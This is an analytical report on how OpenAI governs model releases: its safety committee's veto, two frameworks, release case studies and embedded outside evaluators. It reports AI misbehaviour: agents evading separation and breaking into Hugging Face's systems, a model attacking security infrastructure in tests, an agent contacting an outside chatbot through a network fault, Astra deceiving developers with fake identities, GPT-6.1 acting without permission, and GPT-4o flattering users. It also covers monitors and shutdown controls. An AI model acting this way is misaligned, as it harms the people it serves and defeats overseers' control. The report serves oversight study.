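It is less clear whether a launch has to wait for the committee or goes ahead unless the committee objects. An approval right suggests that it has to wait, while a power to halt suggests that it goes ahead by default. The memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor a full account of that practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, quotes court testimony in which the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, referred to requests for data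 "prior to final review" and to two formal requests for delay. His remarks hint that releases do wait for the committee.

The California memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security issues. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. If an executive argues that delaying a release would lose the company a billion dollars, the directors should not count that. They may still consider an argument that the delay would keep a useful medical tool from patients, because that concerns the mission, so they could still disagree about whether to delay.

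Under these terms, nobody in the company's management can overrule the SSC. The nonprofit's board granted the committee's authority by written consent in September 2024, however, and could presumably amend it. California must receive advance notice of any material change, although the memorandum gives the attorney general no express right to refuse one. He could take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. These restrictions make the committee's power much harder to remove than anything in the Preparedness Framework.

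OpenAI's committee falls between the internal and outside ethics boards that Schuett and colleagues described in 2023. It belongs to a separate legal entity and has a contract, but nearly all of that entity's directors also sit on the company's board.

| Body at OpenAI | Who appoints it | Power over a release | Who can override it | Acts covered | Are decisions published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
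| Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Advisory | Leadership | Deployments under the Preparedness Framework, and some development | Reasoning for major launches, sometimes redacted |
| Leadership | The chief executive, or a delegate | Binding | The board and the SSC | Launches, and acceptance of remaining risk | As above |
| Company board | The nonprofit's board | Binding, on mission grounds only | The SSC on safety; the nonprofit can remove directors | The company's decisions generally | Annual report on the mission |
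| Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the nonprofit's board | Binding | Nobody in management | Releases expressly; other safety matters under an unpublished contract | No requirement to publish each decision |

### A second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI added another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It defines severe harm much more broadly than the older policy, as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. Under the framework, if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has reduced that risk.

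The new document doesn't change the decision-making chain and refers readers to the appendix of the 2025 framework for details of who decides. It does give the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of these risks for European purposes.

Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's newer framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it has the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judge whether safeguards suffice. The newer framework contains neither rule. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI risks penalties under California law if it breaks the newer framework. Promises made only in the Preparedness Framework don't seem to carry that risk, so OpenAI could probably drop the rule on Critical models without breaching the framework the state can enforce.

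OpenAI says the two documents work together. On the day of publication, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. This is a reasonable way to separate legal duties from voluntary ones, but it leaves some of the strictest limits on development voluntary.

### Rules that their authors can rewrite

The people bound by the Preparedness Framework can also change it. The SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides, as it does for a launch. For the newer framework, seven offices or groups may propose updates, including the SAG, the general counsel and executive leadership, and OpenAI's legal department runs the process. The SSC receives material updates "for oversight", and the company must publish them with reasons within 30 days. The committee's approval right may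 also let it refuse a change to the rules, but that depends on the contract.

In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The change came in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others pressed on without strong ones, the world could end up less safe.

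A reviewer who stops the most careful company from releasing a model may let a careless one take the lead. This is a serious argument against a veto, as it is against a written promise to pause. But it depends on how close the rivals are and how badly they would behave, and a company that would lose money by pausing is not well placed to judge either. Someone outside the chain of command could judge both with less at stake.

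OpenAI's 2025 framework has a narrower version of the same reasoning. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are better than an unrestricted right to lower its requirements when a rival does, since outsiders would at least learn of the change, but OpenAI still decides whether it has met them.

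The framework's first real test came in August 2026, when OpenAI found early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had not yet written the standard that a Critical model would have to meet. In the 2025 text, it had promised an update before any model reached that level. In the meantime, the text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

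OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, restarting it on August 28. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised these measures, although the framework had envisioned standards written beforehand.

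A defender can reply that nobody could have written good standards in April 2025 for dangers that appeared in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI used what it had learned to build a test that gave models the chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. OpenAI couldn't have used these results under a rule it was unable to revise.

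So a company needs some freedom to change its rules. The problem in August was that OpenAI wanted to restart the training, and also wrote the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. Requiring the SSC's written consent to any change made while a halt is in force would still let the company respond to new evidence, but would leave the final decision to people with less reason to hurry. OpenAI has said it will revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, but according to Not For Private Gain, the April 2025 version was still in force in September.

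### Part-time directors on two boards

The usefulness of the SSC's power depends on its members' knowledge and independence. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company, though it had hired people for its grant-making. Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements require at least one more such director by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. As of September, OpenAI hadn't named one. It had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

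Overlapping membership makes it awkward for directors to refuse a release. Suppose the company's board has approved a budget that relies on a March launch, and in February the committee considers stopping that launch. Any member who sits on both boards would have to decide whether to undo a plan she had helped make. The memorandum tries to address this with the mission-only rule and annual training in what directors owe to each board. Training may clarify a conflict of loyalties, but the director who has the conflict must still resolve it.

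Overlap could also have an advantage. In Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards, an executive shares less with directors who monitor him more strictly. A director who attends the company's meetings every month may hear about a problem long before an outsider would. The memorandum gives the SSC's chair the right to observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and to receive all the information its directors regularly get, which provides part of this benefit without the overlap. But if the company's board hasn't heard about a fault, the chair won't learn of it this way either.

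The lack of staff would be easier to fix. The memorandum entitles the nonprofit to reasonable free access to the company's employees, research and models, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for several engineers to test a model on its behalf. Because the company's employees might be reluctant to embarrass their managers, the committee would do better to hire some engineers of its own.

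For now the committee probably relies heavily on reports that begin with the company's own testers, the preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whether it still exists matters because the SAG and the SSC, which are further up the chain, cannot act on a danger that no one has measured.

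Kolter has testified that OpenAI did not push back when the SSC used its authority, which is some evidence that the committee's power is real. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI published what the committee had asked for and why, since a company has little reason to resist a short delay it half expected.

### Training and internal use

A release veto takes effect only after developers have trained a model, tested it, and often let their own staff use it for months. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during that period, and Not For Private Gain's chronology shows several chances to stop it. On May 12, OpenAI's agents began using an improvised message board, although the company had meant to keep them apart. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server.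 OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on July 7. The agents eventually got into Hugging Face's systems, where they carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend.

None of those decisions concerned a release. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier failures, or whether it could have stopped the evaluations if someone had. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", which seems to include training, and a right to approve actions relating to safety and security. But the only halt it explicitly mentions is a halt to releases. The committee could argue that restarting an evaluation after a security failure needs its approval, and the company could answer that this is a routine engineering decision. OpenAI has not published the wording that would settle the question.

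The two frameworks also differ in how they cover the stages before release. The Preparedness Framework covers major agents that OpenAI uses only internally, requires safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, and requires further safeguards during the development of Critical models. The newer framework covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model will evade human oversight.

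The gap has a practical cause. A company releases a few large models a year, so a committee can study each one. But the company's researchers may start thousands of training runs and tests, and a board that had to approve them all would either stall the work or sign without reading. Holds suit these decisions better. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August 2026, its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

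In September OpenAI went further in principle with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. If OpenAI made such documentation a firm requirement, the burden of proof would shift to the people who want to continue training. The company called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework.

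OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. During research, models have no access to the internet. Once staff start using a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. The new review before internal deployment is therefore sensibly timed. The SAG may examine decisions at each stage, though apparently it doesn't have to, and the SSC oversees those decisions.

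OpenAI has also built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, but someone has to give the order. On September 20, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. If the alert was of the most serious kind, that was well past the 30-minute limit OpenAI had set in August. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two further barriers.

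Internal use may soon matter more than release. Axios reported in November 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that kept a model internal would never ask for permission to release it, even though the model might be writing the company's code and running its experiments every day. The authority of OpenAI's SSC over such a model would then depend on which actions qualify as relating to safety and security under its unpublished contract.

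## Release decisions in which warnings were followed, overruled or bypassed

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, although some expert testers who had tried it by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's post-mortem, describes how OpenAI weighed their concerns against favourable test results. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who received the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. The testers could report their concerns but had no power to stop the launch.

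Users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised poor ideas. OpenAI found that it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after launch and later admitted that releasing it was a mistake.

The tests that gave favourable results were poorly suited to detecting flattery. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used in training, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The A/B tests also largely measured whether users liked the model. None of the launch evaluations measured flattery directly, so the testers were the people most likely to notice it in time.

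The testers' warning was vague. They had commented on tone and style, but nobody had named flattery as the problem. Cancelling every update that made somebody uneasy would block many good ones, but OpenAI could have held this one for a week and asked the testers for examples. The delay would have caused little disruption because the previous version was already in service.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat issues such as deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. This added reasons to stop a launch, but testers still have no veto because someone else decides whether a problem is serious enough.

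A company may go ahead despite a precise warning. In 2022 a majority of Axon's ethics board advised against even a limited trial of Taser-armed drones for police. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. He was entitled to do this because the board was advisory. Axon paused the project when nine board members resigned and publicly explained why.

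The resignations and the surrounding criticism probably achieved what the vote had not, but they left only two members to advise Axon on its next product.

### Models that skipped the review

Advice and vetoes have no effect if the reviewers don't see the model. Two accounts of this come from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the organisation's charitable mission. The trial began in April 2026.

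Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified as a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit. She said Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had evaluated it, according to an article on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The DSB was the joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that reviewed models before release. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, but thought the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

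The board was supposed to review the model, but Microsoft was able to connect it to Bing without waiting, so the board had not yet had the chance to give a warning that anyone could overrule. The model turned out to be fairly harmless, but this doesn't show that the review was unnecessary, since Microsoft went ahead before the board could establish that.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

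Her testimony is good evidence of the conversation, because she took part in it and was under oath, but weaker evidence of what happened to the model. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side was paying 1,500 dollars an hour, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe.

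Musk, who owns a rival AI company, lost the case, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. The verdict on his claims alone does not settle whether Murati's account is correct.

Giving the reviewers a stronger veto would not have helped in either case, and it might have made skipping them more tempting, because a product team that could be refused has more reason to seek an exemption than one that expects only advice. A better remedy is to make launching depend in practice on the reviewers' approval. The engineers who control the servers could refuse to make a model available without a signed certificate, much as a European drug batch cannot go on sale without one. The reviewers would then have to grant any exemption in writing, so a senior executive could not create one by telling a colleague that it existed.

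### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had more formal power than any safety reviewer, because it could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. It did so that November, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". According to MEXC, the deployment in India was one of the warning signs behind the decision.

Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified by video at Musk's trial. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that senior leaders had brought concerns to the board, that Altman had resisted oversight, and that his behaviour had led to repeated crises. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. The board relied on the organisation's leaders for information, so those doubts affected all its other decisions.

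Altman returned five days later, after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Some 700 of them had demanded his return, and Microsoft, a key investor, had intervened. McCauley resigned. Campbell testified that two independent directors left after Altman's return and she worried their replacements lacked the same kind of safety experience.

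For a time OpenAI's board resembled the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, but it eventually learned enough to act. Its dismissal of Sam Altman failed because a dismissal lasts only if the organisation can carry on without the person dismissed. The staff could leave, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. Together, the staff and Microsoft had effective control over who ran the company, although neither had the formal right to choose.

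The episode is only an indirect test of a veto over releases. Employees who would leave over the loss of their chief executive might accept a month's delay to a launch without complaint. The board's public reason was also hard to assess, because its statement named no particular launch or danger. Altman testified at trial that he told the directors it was "a terrible way to execute" the decision, according to Lopatto (2026) in The Verge. They replied that it was too late to stop it.

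A director who considers blocking a launch today knows what happened to the people who last confronted the chief executive. She is more likely to use a power that only delays the launch without removing him.

### The committee's unpublished delays

Until September 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) only made recommendations. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI then gave it the authority to delay launches until the company had addressed safety concerns, and that Altman left the committee. It is hard to tell how much difference the new authority made, because OpenAI changed the committee's membership at the same time and published no record of whether it had followed the committee's earlier advice.

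Most of what the public knows about the committee's use of this power comes from testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave at the same trial. The committee had formally asked for a delay twice (Lopatto and Field, 2026), and its requests for information had held up a model on many other occasions, according to Not For Private Gain.

The requests for data may have had more effect than the formal delays. A committee that asks for another test doesn't have to declare the model dangerous, and the company can comply without admitting a fault. If the launch has to wait for the test results, the request also delays it briefly.

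Kolter's quoted testimony doesn't establish whether the extra data revealed a problem or led the company to change any model, so the delays may not have averted any danger. Some may have happened only because a test report was late. Outsiders also don't know which models the two formal requests concerned, how long the delays lasted, or how many releases the committee passed without comment.

Kolter also has an interest in presenting his committee as effective, though he spoke under oath and gave a modest number. His testimony supports only the conclusion that the committee has asked OpenAI to wait and OpenAI has waited. He described no case in which the committee outright refused a release that the company badly wanted.

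In July 2025, OpenAI publicly delayed an open model that may be one of Kolter's two. It had planned to publish the weights the following week, but Altman announced that the team needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and that he did not know how long this would take. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) also quotes Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, as saying, "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI had been able to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days, but it could not have recalled these weights once they were published. It published them in early August, about three weeks late.

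### The Astra slowdown

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability in Astra, its next major model. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, so the government does not appear to have ordered the pause.

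This warning was far more specific than the one about GPT-4o. The Preparedness Framework already defined the Critical level as, among other things, the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, so staff could compare Astra's results with that definition. In later tests by experts, Astra built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer, as OpenAI reported on September 1. An executive could still have argued about how to respond, but would have had difficulty dismissing such a result as a matter of taste.

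The written rule probably also helped. The framework already called for a halt at the Critical level, so the people who raised the concern didn't have to persuade anyone that such a result deserved a response. They still depended on management to apply the rule, and management did so while Anthropic, a close rival, was declining to stop. A few days before OpenAI gave details of its pause in training, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

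OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This was 27 days after it announced the slowdown. A limited number of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

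OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Less than four weeks after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but the finding suggests that the August slowdown left some serious problems unsolved.

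### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons. She told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026). It did poorly on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. It also tended to push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even if that might be unsafe. Jain also told reporters that the model showed high levels of deception.

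OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat problems of this sort as grounds for blocking a launch. The decision is consistent with that promise, though the company was also under much more pressure by then, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

It is harder to establish who decided. An Associated Press story in Newsday, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers and the decision to the company. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had "chosen" not to release the model, and Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", with no sign that a government required it. Jain explained the decision publicly but did not necessarily make it. Under OpenAI's rules, its leadership could have made the decision on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, or the SSC could have halted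 the release.

OpenAI has not named the person or body responsible, so the most visible cancellation of an AI model so far can't count as evidence for either advisory or veto power. If leadership stopped the model on advice, the warning worked without a veto behind it, but if the committee had said it would refuse, the case shows that a veto can have an effect before anyone formally uses it.

### What the delays cost

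The worked comparison of a warning and a veto used an assumed cost of 10 million dollars for stopping a harmless release. OpenAI's accounts of its delays don't include a real figure to replace it. OpenAI wrote in its August 18 post that stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research."

According to the post, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could resume. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, so the delays fell more heavily on work meant to improve its products.

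Much of this resulted from rebuilding insecure research systems, which OpenAI would have needed to do sooner or later, rather than from delaying a release. Because the company had not announced a launch date for Astra, outsiders cannot tell how much earlier than September 3 it would have come out without the delay.

The conditions on the release may have cost OpenAI more than the delay did. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considers sales of AI for cyberdefense a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new chief revenue officer. Yet only a handful of partners could use Astra's most advanced abilities in that field. OpenAI also warned customers that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks not obviously related to cybersecurity.

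The Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the news that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 came at an awkward time, one day before DevDay, its annual conference for developers. Jackson saw users promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Reece expected the delay to disappoint people already tempted away by the price and quality of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. These are early reactions, and people who say they will cancel a subscription don't always do it.

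OpenAI's loss from shelving the new version may have been modest. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, so OpenAI gave up only the extra revenue that an improved version would have earned. It also kept the underlying model to build later versions on, so most of the training remained useful. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter noted the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the shelved version's planned launch.

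A month's delay can matter more when a rival is about to launch something similar. In July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open model Kimi K2 hours before OpenAI announced that it was delaying its own, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Developers who wanted a strong open model that week could use Kimi K2, and they had no release date for OpenAI's.

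Going ahead with a release can also harm the developer. OpenAI had to withdraw the GPT-4o update and explain itself in public. In August 2026, after several senior safety staff had left the company, Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, staff had real authority over this decision too, because the threat of departures gave the chief executive a reason to slow down. The same kind of threat had brought him back to the company in 2023.

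### Why some warnings succeeded

The table compares the cases in which the model or product, the decision and the outcome are reasonably clear.

| Case | Timing and content of the warning | What stopping would cost | What happened | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's drones, 2022 | A vote against a limited trial, weeks before the announcement | A new product | Overruled, then paused | Resignations |
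| GPT-4 in India | None, since the review had not taken place | A short wait | Bypassed | Statements by staff, later under oath |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Vague unease just before launch | Very little | Overruled, then withdrawn | Users noticed the fault |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | A wish for more tests, about a week before launch | Ground lost to rivals | Delayed about three weeks | Altman's announcement |
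| Astra, August 2026 | Test results that might cross a written threshold, during development | Delay to the company's main product | Slowed, then released with limits | The company's announcement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse test results than its predecessor's, shortly before a planned October launch | An upgrade, on the eve of a conference | Shelved | A newspaper interview and a company statement |

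OpenAI acted on measurements in both Astra cases and overrode an impression with GPT-4o. This fits the models of advice, in which a decision-maker discounts opinions more heavily than evidence he can check. It also suggests that a tester should try to turn her unease into something others can reproduce, such as twenty conversations in which the model praises a terrible plan. But a specific warning wasn't enough at Axon, whose board had considered almost exactly the product that Smith announced. He and the board disagreed about whether armed drones were a good idea, which no test result would have settled.

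An early warning gives a company more options. In August, OpenAI could pause some of the work on Astra, improve the safeguards and still release the model within a month. With GPT-6.1 it had less time before the planned launch, and it dropped that version. The testers of GPT-4o raised concerns when the update was almost ready, so managers had to choose between launching it and disappointing the people who had built it. But the open-weight model shows that a company can also stop a release late, at least when it knows that it can't take the release back.

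OpenAI slowed Astra, its most important model, even though waiting was expensive, but overrode a warning about a minor update that it could have delayed at little cost. One likely reason is that Astra's potential harm was also much greater. People may also have taken less care over the small update because it looked routine. Companies could guard against this by automatically holding minor releases for a short time, since a false alarm does the least damage there.

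Publicity may explain as much as any of these. By August 2026, OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees and officials were watching, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Another serious incident would have been far more damaging then than in April 2025. Because OpenAI's tests, its rules and its leadership's attention had all changed between those dates, half a dozen cases aren't enough to show which change made the difference.

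There is no public evidence in any of these cases that somebody with a veto forced an unwilling company to stop. OpenAI's management announced or explained the delays itself. These cases show that a company can act on a warning when its managers take the danger seriously, but they are little evidence of what would happen if the managers didn't.

### The cases nobody hears about

Outsiders learn of a warning only when someone has a reason to reveal it. If a tester reports a fault and her manager fixes it, neither is likely to tell a newspaper. If the manager ignores her and nothing goes wrong, he won't mention it, and she may be bound by a confidentiality agreement or unwilling to risk her job. The public record therefore leaves out most cases in which a warning was quietly followed or overruled.

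Publicly known cases can make a company appear to follow warnings less often or more often than it does. Suppose a company receives 100 serious warnings, follows 80 and overrules 20. If 5 percent of the followed warnings and 30 percent of the overruled ones become public, outsiders see four followed and six overruled, and estimate that the company follows 40 percent of warnings. If the company instead announces a fifth of the warnings it followed, and only one overruled warning leaks, outsiders see 16 followed and one overruled, and estimate 94 percent.

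OpenAI's record probably contains both distortions. The company itself published the Astra decisions, which reflect well on it. Murati's testimony came out because a hostile litigant was looking for evidence against Altman. The same trial revealed the SSC's two formal delays, which had remained private even though they also reflected well on OpenAI, so companies evidently don't publicise every warning they heed.

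The public record also tends to make warnings look more reliable than they are, because an overruled warning becomes news when the feared harm occurs, as it did with GPT-4o. If the testers had felt uneasy about five earlier updates that turned out to be fine, hardly anyone outside the company would know. A manager who remembered those false alarms might have had a better reason to ignore the sixth warning than readers of the post-mortem would assume.

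A count across releases would be more useful than another dramatic case. For each release, a company could record whether anyone objected, how serious they thought the fault was, who decided, and what happened in the following months. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose part of this in its first annual report on its mission, specifically when and how its Safety and Security Committee had required safeguards or delayed a release. The group also asked for the written consent that sets out the committee's authority.

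## Outside testers and governments

Outside testers can find faults that a company's own staff have missed, but none of the contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI have described lets the testers stop a release. Some governments can stop one, though mostly after the launch and on limited grounds.

### Working inside someone else's company

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. A tester might then find a serious fault a week before the launch, when the only good fix would be to retrain the model. She would also know little about how the model had behaved while the company's staff were using it. Apollo argues that tests of the final version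 could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints part of a contract that gave testers no veto over the company's models and also required them to get its written approval before publishing. OpenAI said it checked their reports for confidentiality and accuracy. It offered to pay all its testers and said that payment never depended on the results.

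In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, had begun receiving this access.

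*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic in detail. Six METR employees get company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The main exclusions are customer data, legally privileged information and the internal design of the models, which Anthropic may still share if it seems relevant enough.

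Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators also work with its competitors and might leak something by accident. The worry is reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. The six employees are also kept apart from the rest of METR, so they can't discuss what they see with colleagues who might recognise a problem.

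Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can demand redactions, but only of information in categories set beforehand, such as confidential intellectual property. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories. METR can respond by telling readers what access it had and whether it thought a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest access level still need its approval to publish.

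OpenAI signed its agreements in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's own risk team can see | Anthropic decides which passages it may redact |
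| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether monitoring would notice | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The company's own alignment tests | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
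| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, including during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The restriction on reporting what employees say could matter a good deal. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week in October, Apollo cannot report this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds a log that shows it. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but casual remarks are also one of the main things an evaluator gains by working on site. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

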